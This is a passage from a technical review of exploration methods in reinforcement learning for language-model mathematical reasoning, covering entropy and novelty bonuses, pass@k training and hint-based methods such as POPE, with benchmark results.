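| A, B, C: usual substitution | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| D: geometric argument | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| E: random words | 6.0 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Entropy and prediction error rank the random words first, and the representation bonus puts them level with the geometric argument.

### How a small bonus becomes the whole signal

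Tuyls and colleagues multiply their bonus by 0.01 before adding it to the correctness reward. If D's answer is correct, this bonus is too small to do harm, because GRPO gives D an advantage of +2.00, E −0.49 and each of the other three −0.50, almost the same as without a bonus.

If all five attempts are wrong, their rewards differ only because of the bonus. After division by the standard deviation, D and E each get +1.22 and the others get −0.82, even if the bonus has a weight of only 0.0001. Training therefore reinforces random words as strongly as a new line of argument, and the correctness reward can't correct the mistake on these problems.

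This may explain why Tuyls and colleagues switch the bonus off for any group in which every attempt is wrong, a setting described in the appendix of the same paper. They found that leaving it on hurt performance. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it would keep the bonus small in such groups, but the bonus would not push the model in a better direction.

### Why raising entropy produces nonsense

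Suppose a model gives one sensible next token a probability of 90% and another sensible one 10%. The entropy is 0.33. Raising the second token to 20% would increase the entropy to 0.50, and this is the kind of exploration a developer wants. But moving 1% of the probability onto 150,000 other tokens, spread evenly, would also increase it to 0.50. A response of 1,000 tokens would then contain about ten random ones. Each random token also makes the tokens after it harder to predict, which raises entropy further.

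*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with an entropy bonus. When the bonus had a weight of β = 0.005, entropy exploded by step 40, leaving the first token's probabilities nearly uniform across the vocabulary and the responses largely meaningless. With β = 0.001, entropy did not explode, but a bonus weak enough to be safe may also achieve little. In the paper's main comparison, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 44.5% with the plain entropy bonus and 44.2% without it.

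SIREN restricts the entropy bonus by computing entropy only over the most probable tokens at each position, and by applying the bonus only where the model is least certain. These positions often hold words such as "Then" that determine where the reasoning goes next. SIREN also pulls entropy towards its starting level instead of pushing it as high as possible. Average accuracy rose to 46.1%, and accuracy by majority vote over several answers rose from 48.7% to 54.6%. The starting model already had an average accuracy of 21.3%, so these gains show that restricted entropy bonuses can improve a model that already solves some problems.

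Keeping entropy steady isn't enough either. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) also found that a simple entropy bonus often led to incoherent text, and that other methods kept entropy moderate but still performed well below the paper's own method. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that common ways of preventing low entropy can raise it too far.

### Tests on problems with 128 failures

Qu and colleagues come closest to testing exploration from zero. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on their hard set and tracked how many problems it solved at least once in eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. Plain training eventually earned some reward on about 6% of the problems. The same paper reports a much higher pass@16 of 32.9% for training on the hard set alone, but that score was measured with twice as many attempts and twice as many tokens, which explains at least part of the gap.

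Adding an entropy bonus and a KL penalty left the share of solved problems close to that of plain training. Entropy rose sharply early in the run, and the model never recovered.

They then removed the bonus and loosened the clipping limit. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion. With an upper limit of 0.2, the probability of a token in a correct response can rise from 50% to 60%, but that of a rare token can rise only from 0.1% to 0.12%. DAPO raised the upper limit to 0.28 so that the probabilities of rare tokens in successful responses could grow faster.

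On the hard problems, a looser limit also made entropy explode, and the model again solved no more problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the rare correct responses. One update can't make such a response likely as a whole, but it can raise the probability of individual tokens in it. These are often words such as "Wait" or "maybe", which many continuations can follow. The model then assigns less probability to its usual reasoning without having learned the correct solution, and repeated updates make this worse.

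The clipping limit could not have produced a first success, because it only restricts how far a non-zero advantage can change a token's probability.

The entropy result depends on how strong the bonus was. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a fivefold difference in β separated stable training from collapse, so a weaker bonus might have kept Qu and colleagues' model coherent. But neither study gives a reason to expect that a weaker bonus would have helped the model solve more of the hard problems.

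### Training directly for pass@k

Another way to encourage variety is to reward the group for containing at least one success. Best-of-N-aware training, which failed on the star graph, has this objective. Qu and colleagues tried a similar one on their hard problems.

If c of n attempts are correct, an estimate of pass@k is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

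Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. To train for this objective, each attempt gets a weight, which takes the place of its reward:

correct attempt: k/n

wrong attempt: (k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)]

The bracket is the chance that k − 1 other attempts, drawn at random from the group, include a success. A wrong attempt gets some of the credit for other attempts' successes, so training discourages unusual failures less. The table gives the weights for a group of eight with one success.

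| k | Correct attempt | Each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

With k = 8, all the weights are equal, so subtracting the group average leaves no update. If no attempt is correct, all the weights are zero for every k.

In the experiment, increasing k consistently lowered both the share of problems solved at least once and pass@1. Qu and colleagues argue that the objective moves reward towards wrong attempts and so narrows the gap between right and wrong ones. The table only partly supports this, because the gap narrows relative to the weight of a correct attempt but grows in absolute terms, from 0.125 at k = 1 to 0.29 at k = 4.

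The gradient of the exact objective raises a further doubt about this explanation:

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p

With k = 8, a problem with a success rate of 1% counts about 7.5 times as much as in ordinary training, and one with a success rate of 50% counts a sixteenth as much. The objective should therefore favour problems that the model solves occasionally, so the formula doesn't explain why the objective did worse than ordinary training on those problems. It does explain the failure at p = 0, because ∇p is zero there and multiplying it by any weight still gives zero.

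### Representation-based exploration in sampling and in training

Tuyls and colleagues first tested their bonus without any training. For each problem, they sampled a pool of responses, usually 6,400, from a fixed model. They then picked responses one at a time, always taking the one with the highest bonus given those already picked, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one.

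For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved efficiency by more than 50% over random picking on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The benefit was largest on the hardest problems. In Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, Microsoft's Phi-4 needed about a third as many checks on the hardest puzzles. Weak models gained nothing or did worse, perhaps because their hidden states represent the reasoning less well.

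Picking reduces the number of checks, but the model still has to write all 6,400 responses. This helps when checking is expensive, as in laboratory work on proteins, but running a mathematics checker costs almost nothing. Picking also can't find a correct response if the pool contains none. When Tuyls and colleagues filled the pool by sampling at a high temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely, the bonus no longer helped. They suspect that incoherent responses looked novel, as attempt E does in the example.

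A smaller experiment used the bonus to guide each token as the model wrote it. This method solved more problems than ordinary sampling with budgets above roughly 500 to 640 attempts per problem, and fewer with smaller budgets. The test used the 200 hardest problems in the MATH dataset that GPT-4o mini had solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, adding the bonus to the reward. The bonus helped mainly at large k. Ordinary GRPO raised pass@k at small k but lowered it at large k, whereas training with the bonus preserved or improved it at large k. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. Each training step took about 1.37 times as long. The bonus was off when every attempt in a group failed, so it could help on a problem only after the model had solved it at least once.

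An independent comparison found less consistent results. In *Guided-RLVR*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added the same bonus to GRPO on two models. With Qwen3-4B, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.9% to 37.3%, and pass@128 rose from 63.3% to 80.0% (from 19 of the 30 problems to 24), but pass@1 on MATH fell from 65.0% to 61.0%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average over ten scores rose by less than one point, and the model's solutions on MATH were less varied in both sentences and equations than those of ordinary GRPO. Rewarding distance between hidden states therefore doesn't guarantee more varied reasoning.

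### Exploration-Distillation

Rewarding novelty can damage a model even when it leads the model to new solutions. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (Punjwani and Goldblum, 2026) therefore proposes Exploration-Distillation, a method that trains two copies of the same starting model. Only one copy, the explorer, receives a novelty bonus. The other, the student, learns from the explorer only through selected solutions.

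The explorer's reward is

r = correctness + λ × novelty × [1 if correct, otherwise 0] + length penalty

Correctness is +1 or −1, novelty is a version of the prediction error from random network distillation, and λ here is the weight of the bonus, usually 0.5. The length penalty, which comes from DAPO, lies between −1 and 0. Only correct attempts receive the bonus, so every correct attempt gets a higher reward than every wrong one, however large λ is. Punjwani and Goldblum restrict the bonus this way because training became unstable when they gave it to all attempts. The model could then raise its reward by generating what they call "novel garbage".

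Once the explorer is trained, the method keeps only solutions that reach the correct answer, finish within the token limit and contain no repetitive loops. It then selects the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total. The student first imitates these solutions through supervised fine-tuning, then trains with DAPO using correctness as the only reward. The cycle can repeat, with each student as the starting model for the next round, and several explorers can run in parallel.

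Each run had 300 reinforcement learning steps, with four problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem, for a total of 19,200 attempts. The explorers used 200 of these steps and the students used 100. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, including three years of AIME.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 / pass@64 | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 / pass@64 | Ministral-3-3B, pass@1 / pass@64 |
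|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.4% / 73.8% | 61.1% / 79.9% | 28.0% / 56.5% |
| DAPO | 45.6% / 74.6% | 62.6% / 81.1% | 29.6% / 60.1% |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3% / 76.2% | 63.6% / 82.8% | 30.9% / 62.4% |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1% / 74.4% | 62.2% / 80.8% | 29.2% / 59.2% |
| Exploration-Distillation, one round | 48.9% / 77.8% | 64.7% / 84.5% | 32.2% / 64.6% |
| Exploration-Distillation, several rounds | 51.8% / 83.0% | 66.5% / 87.6% | 34.8% / 72.6% |

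A single round beat DAPO even when DAPO ran for four times as many steps. Adding the bonus directly to DAPO made the model slightly worse at mathematics than DAPO alone, even though only correct attempts earned it. Adding the bonus also lowered scores on general tests of knowledge, logic and instruction following below those of the starting model. These drops were small, but the mathematics reward didn't measure them, so training on it couldn't correct them.

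Exploring also produces more wrong answers. In 64 attempts at an AIME 2024 problem, the 1.7-billion-parameter starting model gave about 9 different answers on average, an explorer with λ = 0.5 gave about 13, and one with λ = 2 gave about 24. Each problem has only one right answer, so the additional answers were all wrong. The filter removes them before the student trains.

Both the filter and the student's own reinforcement learning seem necessary. On AIME 2024, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 52.8% with both. Removing either one lowered the score to 49.8%, slightly below DAPO's 50.1%. The choice of bonus mattered less. Replacing prediction error with the bonus from Tuyls and colleagues lowered the average over the five benchmarks from 48.9% to 48.1%, still above DAPO. None of these comparisons uses an explorer trained without a bonus, so they don't separate the benefit of novelty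 from that of fine-tuning on short, correct solutions.

### Who should receive the bonus

If only correct attempts receive a novelty bonus, a group of attempts that all fail receives none, and the update from correctness and novelty is still zero. Such a bonus can help a model find more ways to solve a problem it has already solved, but it can't produce the first solution. If incorrect attempts can also receive the bonus, a group of failures does produce an update, but that update may reinforce nonsense.

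This is less of a dilemma in a game such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player usually has to survive traps to see a new room, so unfamiliar scenes tend to mean progress. But a language model can easily write an unfamiliar string of words, and nearly all such strings are useless.

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, did the opposite of Exploration-Distillation and gave a prediction-error bonus only to wrong attempts. They reason that exploration is most useful where the model is still making mistakes, and that giving the bonus to correct attempts too makes those attempts unstable. They also add the bonus after GRPO computes the advantages, so a lack of novelty can't turn a correct attempt's positive advantage negative.

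When every attempt in a group fails, the bonus makes all of them more likely, with the strongest push for the most unfamiliar. In a group of eight with one success, each failure starts with an advantage of −0.38, so any bonus above 0.38 would make training reinforce a wrong answer. Even so, training did not collapse. With Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 82.5% on GSM8K and from 67.1% to 71.3% on a set of Countdown puzzles. Rewarding failures is therefore not always destructive, at least on problems where successes are common enough to keep steering the model toward correct answers.

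Other results show small losses or small gains. Yang and colleagues use a bonus for reasoning that makes the model's final answer more predictable. When they gave it to all attempts instead of only certain correct ones, pass@1 on MATH fell from 65.6% to 64.6%. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by looking up paragraphs, with a bonus for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The agent became able to solve four new problems but lost the ability to solve three others, a smaller net gain than from training on correctness alone.

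The studies differ in where they start as well as in whom they pay.

| Study | Attempts that can earn the bonus | Starting success |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, entropy bonus | All | None in 128 attempts at each problem |
| Jiang and colleagues | All | 21% average accuracy |
| Tuyls and colleagues, training | All, if at least one in the group is correct | Standard problem sets, with many solved |
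| Gao and colleagues | Wrong ones only | Standard problem sets, with many solved |
| Punjwani and Goldblum | Correct ones only | 28% to 61% average pass@1 |

Only Qu and colleagues specifically chose problems that the model had repeatedly failed, and they tested an entropy bonus. Bonuses based on representations or prediction error probably also fail when the model starts with no successes, but this is less well tested. The most direct evidence is that Tuyls and colleagues got better results when they switched off the bonus for groups in which every attempt failed.

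### Changing what the model samples

All these bonuses act after the model has written its attempts. Yang and colleagues point out that if the model rarely writes a certain kind of solution, a group of attempts will seldom contain one, whatever the reward formula.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Knows Another Way* that a model's attempts at a problem often cluster around one strategy. If that strategy fails, the whole group of attempts fails, even though the model may be able to carry out another that would work. Their method adds prompts that suggest particular strategies and gives more attempts to the prompts most likely to produce a mix of successes and failures.

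Training on correctness may make this clustering worse. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) grouped about 20,000 solutions to 235 AIME problems by the meaning of each step. Models trained by reinforcement learning had stronger preferences between different next steps than models that had only imitated a teacher, and they sampled fewer distinct steps. The narrowing affected the mathematical approach as well as the wording. The same models recovered better from distracting steps, which may be why they succeed more often on a single attempt.

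Yang and colleagues also intervene during sampling. A small network detects ends of sentences where the model is uncertain and raises the probability of a connecting word such as "Wait" to about 50%. With Qwen3-4B and GRPO, this increased pass@128 on AIME 2024 from 63.3% to 83.3%, one problem more than with the representation bonus. The small network first learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, so part of the improvement may come from that model.

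Both methods can steer a model toward reasoning it rarely tries on its own. Neither gives the model an idea it lacks, so if every strategy it can reach fails on a problem, the group still contains no successful attempt.

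## Starting from part of a reference solution

Many competition problems come with a worked solution, which can supply an idea that the model lacks. In Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE, January 2026), Qu and colleagues use the solution as a hint rather than as a target for supervised fine-tuning, its more obvious use. POPE shows the model the opening of the solution, lets it write the rest and scores the final answer as usual. "Privileged" refers to information that the model has during training but not afterwards.

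On a set of problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row, training with these hints raised the model's pass@16 without hints to 42.5%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary training. Supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions gave 12.4%.

### From a solution to a training set

The method needs a solution to each hard problem, usually one written by a person. Qu and colleagues cut each solution at several evenly spaced points and gave the resulting openings, or prefixes, to the starting model. They kept the shortest prefix from which the model reached the right answer at least once. A longer one would make success more likely but leave the model less to work out. If no prefix led to success, they used a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.

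The prompt contains the problem, the prefix and an instruction to study the partial solution, identify what it has established and continue from where it stops. The training set includes every hard problem twice, once with the prefix and once without. Each version has its own group of eight attempts, so GRPO never compares an attempt that had the prefix with one that didn't. The prefixes stay the same throughout training.

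One of the problems asks for the smallest λ such that

Σ a_i / √(a_i² + a_{i+1}² + … + a_{i+k}²) ≤ λ

for all positive numbers a₁ to a_n. Here n is at least 4k, and the sequence wraps around, so that a₁ follows a_n. In the prefix, the author gives names to the sum and its denominators, then proposes trying the sequence 1, x, x² and so on, with a small x. The prefix ends there.

The model now has to work out what happens as x shrinks. Each number becomes far larger than the ones after it, so the first n − k terms of the sum approach 1. The last k terms approach 0, because their denominators wrap around to include the large a₁. The sum therefore approaches n − k, which is the answer. A full solution would also prove that no other sequence does better, but the grading program checks only the final answer, so this short calculation is enough to earn the reward.

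Suppose three of eight attempts with the prefix succeed. Qu and colleagues subtract the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so each success gets an advantage of +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375. If all eight attempts without the prefix fail, that group still contributes nothing to the update. The prefix is part of the prompt, so training doesn't directly make the model more likely to write it.

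### Why practice with a prefix could help without one

Let r be the chance that the model reaches a promising intermediate point unaided, and c the chance that it finishes correctly from there. If there is no other route to the answer, its success rate is r × c. If both are 1%, the success rate is 0.01%, and 0.08% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. Practice with the prefix can raise c. If c reaches 80%, the success rate without the prefix rises to 0.8%, and about 6% of groups contain a success that ordinary training can reinforce.

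This doesn't help if r is zero, and a model might never write anything like the prefix by itself. Qu and colleagues argue that backtracking helps. Reasoning models often check earlier steps, return to the start and try again. When a model does this after reading a prefix, it also practises continuing from points closer to the bare problem, which it has a better chance of reaching unaided. The model doesn't have to reproduce the prefix word for word, since different texts can lead to similar internal states.

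To test the explanation, they changed the instruction, telling the model to use the partial solution silently and not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to any of it. Compared with the model trained with the original instruction, the model trained this way solved more problems when it had the prefix but had a lower pass@32 without it.

The λ problem gives some idea of the difference. After training with the original instruction, the model, working unaided, considered making each number much larger than those after it, and wrote that the wrap-around limits this. That is the idea behind the prefix, although the model never wrote down the sequence of powers. After training with the modified instruction, it tried making all the numbers equal, which has little to do with the prefix.

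The test supports the view that transfer depends on overlap between attempts with and without help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking, because the modified instruction also stopped the model from restating the hint. If a model restates the hint and then succeeds, training reinforces the restatement along with the rest of the response. Some of the transfer may therefore come from practice at writing the solution's ideas, which is closer to imitation than the method's description suggests.

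### Results with and without hints

Each cell in the table shows pass@1 and then pass@16, both measured without any hint. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, which is generally harder than AIME.

| Training | Hard set | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% / 7.4% | 48.1% / 77.3% | 29.1% / 53.0% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% / 32.9% | 49.6% / 81.4% | 31.0% / 63.8% |
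| Hard problems, POPE | 15.5% / 42.5% | 53.1% / 82.6% | 37.8% / 67.5% |
| SFT on full solutions | 2.0% / 12.4% | 33.9% / 64.1% | 24.5% / 48.1% |
| SFT on prefixes with the model's own endings | 5.1% / 24.5% | 38.1% / 77.6% | 30.1% / 50.9% |
| Hard + about 1,000 easy | 2.2% / 25.1% | 61.9% / 83.8% | 37.0% / 60.1% |
| Hard + about 1,000 easy, POPE | 14.0% / 36.4% | 62.0% / 84.3% | 40.5% / 70.4% |

When the model trains on hard problems alone, POPE's advantage on the hard set is mostly in pass@16, where it is about ten percentage points, or roughly 25 more of the 256 problems solved within 16 attempts. Pass@1 rose by only two points, so the model still solved many of these problems unreliably.

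The hard set is also the training set, and a full run would show the model each version of a problem about 62 times, which is enough to memorise some final answers. HMMT provides better evidence that the model learned something general. Pass@1 on HMMT was 37.8% with POPE, compared with 31.0% with plain training.

The hints make a larger difference when the training set also contains many easy problems. They kept pass@1 on the hard set at 14.0%, avoiding the steep loss that Qu and colleagues attribute to ray interference. The AIME score hardly changed, probably because the easy problems are already good practice for it, but pass@16 on HMMT rose by ten points.

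*Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested an independent implementation of POPE on a different model. The training set was 595 problems from the MATH dataset that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 64 times. After four passes through the training data, pass@1 on these problems was 6.8% with POPE and 1.0% with plain GRPO. Average pass@1 on three other sets of mathematics problems was 30.3% with POPE and 27.8% without. In single runs with smaller models, the gain on these other sets fell to 0.5 points at 3 billion parameters and 0.3 points at 1.5 billion.

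### Why imitation did worse

Human solutions are usually concise. They omit the false starts and checks that a reasoning model writes out, so they give little guidance on how to find the steps. *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the POPE paper, describes human solutions as correct but extremely hard to learn from.

Qu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the reference solutions, whether for many passes or few, gave reinforcement learning a worse starting point. After many passes, the model memorised the solutions and its attempts became too similar to explore anything new. After fewer passes, it could no longer reason reliably in its original style but had not learned the human style either.

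Fine-tuning on the same prefixes as POPE, each completed with a successful ending that the model had written itself, avoided the worst of the damage. It still did worse than plain reinforcement learning, even after further reinforcement learning. The model's entropy had collapsed and stayed low. This fine-tuning used the same information as POPE, so results can depend as much on how a method uses a solution as on whether it has one.

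An off-policy alternative called LUFFY replaces one of the model's own attempts in the group with a reference solution, so the group always contains a success. Qu and colleagues could not get it to train stably using human solutions to their hard problems. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) were able to include it in a comparison in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, using DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 15,000 problems of mixed difficulty. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

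| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 17.8% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| SFT | 8.2% | 23.2% | 41.5% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% | 68.7% |
| LUFFY | 14.7% | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Self-hinting | 23.9% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Fine-tuning made all three models worse, even though DeepSeek-R1 writes long reasoning with plenty of checking, so concise writing can't be the only problem with imitation. Liao and colleagues attribute the fine-tuning results to overfitting, and LUFFY's instability to a mismatch between the two models' styles. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer may also have hurt, because a model that has learned to reason at length but not to finish promptly will run out of space. The comparison favours reinforcement learning somewhat, because its scores come from the best checkpoint of each run and the fine-tuning scores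 come from the last.

Imitation can still help in other cases, as supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions did on the star-graph puzzle. But the Qwen3 model had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning in mathematics, so fine-tuning could easily damage its existing skills.

### Hints written during training

A fixed prefix can reveal more of the solution than the model needs as it improves, or it can fail to address the mistake the model is making. Other methods therefore generate hints during training.

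In SAGE, a self-hinting method from Liao and colleagues, the model first makes a group of attempts at a problem without help. If they all fail, the same model reads a reference solution and writes itself a hint, which it uses in a new group of attempts. The hints have three levels of detail, and the method moves to the next level only if the whole group fails again.

Liao and colleagues illustrate the levels with a problem about the bases b in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. The first hint is to rewrite both numerals in terms of b. The second adds that b + 7 must divide any combination of the two expressions, including one that cancels b. The third gives the calculation (9b + 7) − 9(b + 7), which leaves a constant, and the instruction to list its divisors. The model still has to compute the constant, −56, and find the bases.

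Self-hinting helped most with the weakest model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct never produced a correct answer to 40.2% of the training problems during plain GRPO, and self-hinting reduced this to 30.0%. The share for Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from an already low 1.3% to 1.0%.

Liao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 4,500 problems that had never yielded a success in an earlier run. Average accuracy on the six benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 54.1% without hints, and to between 56.4% and 57.1% with self-written hints, depending on the level. Hints from GPT-5 gave about the same result as self-written ones. This experiment limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which explains why the starting score is so much lower than the 65.8% in the table. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to reason more briefly.

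*MENTOR* (Yue, Yu and colleagues, 2026) bases its hints on the model's mistakes. When every attempt at a problem fails, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the attempts with the correct answer and diagnoses the error. It then writes a hint, judges it and repairs it if necessary.

One problem is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0, which describes two lines. In all four attempts, the model counted 67 pairs on one line and 51 on the other, and answered 118. The first hint was a question about whether any pair belonged to both lines, which the judge rejected as too vague. The revised hint was to check the origin, (0, 0). In all four new attempts, the model subtracted the repeated pair and answered 117.

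The model had done nearly everything right, so this hint corrects a small mistake more than it teaches a method. A hint may also leave the model little to do. The judge forbids hints that state the answer, but "check whether you counted the origin twice" gives the model almost as much information.

Qwen3-4B averaged 87.7% accuracy in mathematics with MENTOR and 82.8% with GRPO. The average weights every problem equally, so it depends heavily on 2,500 validation problems from the same collection as the training set. On AIME 2024, the model scored 73.3% with MENTOR and 60.0% with GRPO, or 22 and 18 of the 30 problems if it made one attempt at each. The paper does not report separate results for problems that the starting model had repeatedly failed, so it provides only indirect evidence about learning when the model starts with no successes.

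A much vaguer hint can also change what a model tries. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini suggest two techniques per problem, such as "Pythagorean theorem", without solving the problem or checking that the techniques apply. On five sets of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 48.9% after training with these suggestions and eight attempts per problem. Plain GRPO reached 45.4% with eight attempts and 48.7% with 32. Lee and colleagues trained on the ordinary DAPO collection. Naming a technique can help only if the model can carry it out.

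The methods differ in where the missing knowledge comes from.

| Method | Hint | Writer of the hint | Source of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Opening of a solution | The solution's author | The solution's author |
| Self-hinting | Plan at one of three levels | The model in training | A solution by DeepSeek-R1 |
| MENTOR | A sentence or two about the mistake | Qwen3-32B | The correct answer and Qwen3-32B |
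| Strategy names | Name of a technique | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini |

Liao and colleagues contrast self-hinting with methods that rely on a stronger model. Their model writes its own hints, but only after reading a complete solution, so the knowledge still comes from outside the model.

### Success that lasts only while the hint is present

All of these methods risk teaching the model to use hints instead of solving problems. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that chooses between two ways of reasoning. A shortcut always succeeds with the hint and never without it. A robust approach succeeds with probability β in both cases. If the model takes the shortcut with probability θ, its success rates are

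with the hint: θ + (1 − θ)β

without the hint: (1 − θ)β

Training with the hint pushes θ towards 1, where success without the hint is zero. POPE's equal mix of problems with and without the hint only partly prevents this. The average of the two success rates is θ/2 + (1 − θ)β, so training still favours the shortcut whenever β is below 50%, as it is on hard problems. The example assumes that the model can't choose differently depending on whether it sees a hint. A real model can, so practice without hints may help more than the formula implies, if it produces some successes.

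Sampling attempts with the hint and then deleting it before computing the update can harm training. The deletion is meant to raise the probability of the response given only the problem, but the update then treats a response sampled with the hint as if it had been sampled without it. When Liao and colleagues tried this, average accuracy fell from 59.2% to 56.5%. Agrawal and colleagues found that it could make training collapse.

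Agrawal and colleagues correct for the mismatch by weighting each attempt by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it. If the success rate is p without the hint and q with it, successful attempts have an average weight of p/q. If p is 0.01% and q is 50%, for example, the hint makes successes 5,000 times as common, but their average weight is 1/5,000. The expected update is therefore the same as in ordinary training, and it is still zero if p is zero. The correction can make the estimate less noisy, but it removes the bias that lets hinted attempts produce an update when the model never succeeds without the hint.

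The working algorithm is less strict because it applies the weights token by token and clips them. Even so, with the correction, the three-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on its hard training problems was only 1.3%, compared with 6.1% for POPE. Its average on other problems was higher, at 25.2% compared with 24.0%. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the correction scored slightly lower than POPE on the hard problems and slightly higher on the others. Correcting the mismatch therefore seems to help general performance more than performance on the problems that needed hints.

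Another option is to choose hints whose benefits are more likely to last. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, train a second model to write hints from the reference solution and one of the learner's failed attempts. They define hint reliance, ρ, as the average over correct responses of

log π(y | x, hint) − log π(y | x)

and prove that p ≥ q × e^(−ρ), where p and q are again the success rates without and with the hint. If q is 50% and ρ is 3, the model must succeed at least 2.5% of the time without the hint. The guarantee weakens quickly for long responses, because ρ adds up over every token. If a hint makes each of 2,000 tokens just 1% more likely, ρ is about 20 and the guaranteed success rate is about one in a billion. Xia and colleagues divide ρ by the length of the response when they score hints, which makes it useful for comparing them but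 gives up the guarantee.

When the hint writer was rewarded only for producing groups with both successes and failures, reliance rose steadily during training. For a geometry problem about a moving point, it wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations, and 38% of attempts then succeeded. A writer that was also penalised for reliance wrote an 18-word hint that only suggested introducing a parameter and then eliminating it. With that hint, 13% of attempts succeeded, which is still enough for most groups of eight to contain a success. Penalising reliance raised the average over the six mathematics benchmarks from 42.7% to 44.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 23.7% to 24.6% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

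*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) describes a method that phases out hints during training. It adjusts the prefix length to keep the success rate near 50%, where groups are most likely to contain both correct and incorrect answers, and eventually removes the prefix.

### Costs and limits

POPE requires little beyond the reference solutions, but someone has to provide them. Qu and colleagues point out that most training problems already have a human solution, though this is truer of competition mathematics than of new research problems or private professional tasks. A related method takes its prefixes from successful attempts in earlier training runs, so no one has to write solutions, but at least one earlier attempt must have succeeded.

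Writing hints during training reduces this preparation but takes more computing time. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, self-hinting took 2.3 times as long as GRPO, and the method of Xia and colleagues took 2.6 times as long. A faster version of self-hinting sets the level of each hint from the model's accuracy in the previous pass through the data. It took 1.2 times as long as GRPO and was slightly less accurate than the full method. Yue and colleagues report 17.9 hours for MENTOR, including the time Qwen3-32B took to write hints, and 15.3 hours for GRPO.

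Qu and colleagues believe that POPE depends on a model's ability to follow instructions and build on text it would not have written. Agrawal and colleagues found smaller gains with smaller models, which fits this view, but those models are also weaker in many other ways, and neither study tested the effect of instruction-following ability alone.

Some problems remain unsolved even with a lot of help. Agrawal and colleagues gave a model progressively longer prefixes on hard MATH problems, and its success rate rose from 9% with no prefix to 79% with the complete solution. Even then, about a fifth of attempts failed. When no prefix leads to a success, POPE's short random prefix is unlikely to do better, and both versions of the problem may keep producing groups of failures. Qu and colleagues suggest that the model may lack the knowledge to use a solution to such a problem, and that training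 may then have to teach it the solution's content directly. They leave open how to do that without the damage they saw from fine-tuning.

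## Reusing successful attempts from earlier runs

Earlier runs on a set of hard problems leave old attempts, a few of which may have reached the right answer. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced PrefixRL, which takes the opening parts (prefixes) of these successful attempts and trains a model to finish them. (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the usual unit of computing work.) Unlike POPE, PrefixRL needs no human solutions.

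### Starting near the end

Researchers had trained simulated robots and video-game players from partway through a known solution before anyone tried it with language models. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to written reasoning. Their method, R3, builds on a procedure in which the model starts near the end of a correct solution, where it has little left to do. Once it can finish from there, the starting point moves back, until the model starts from the problem alone.

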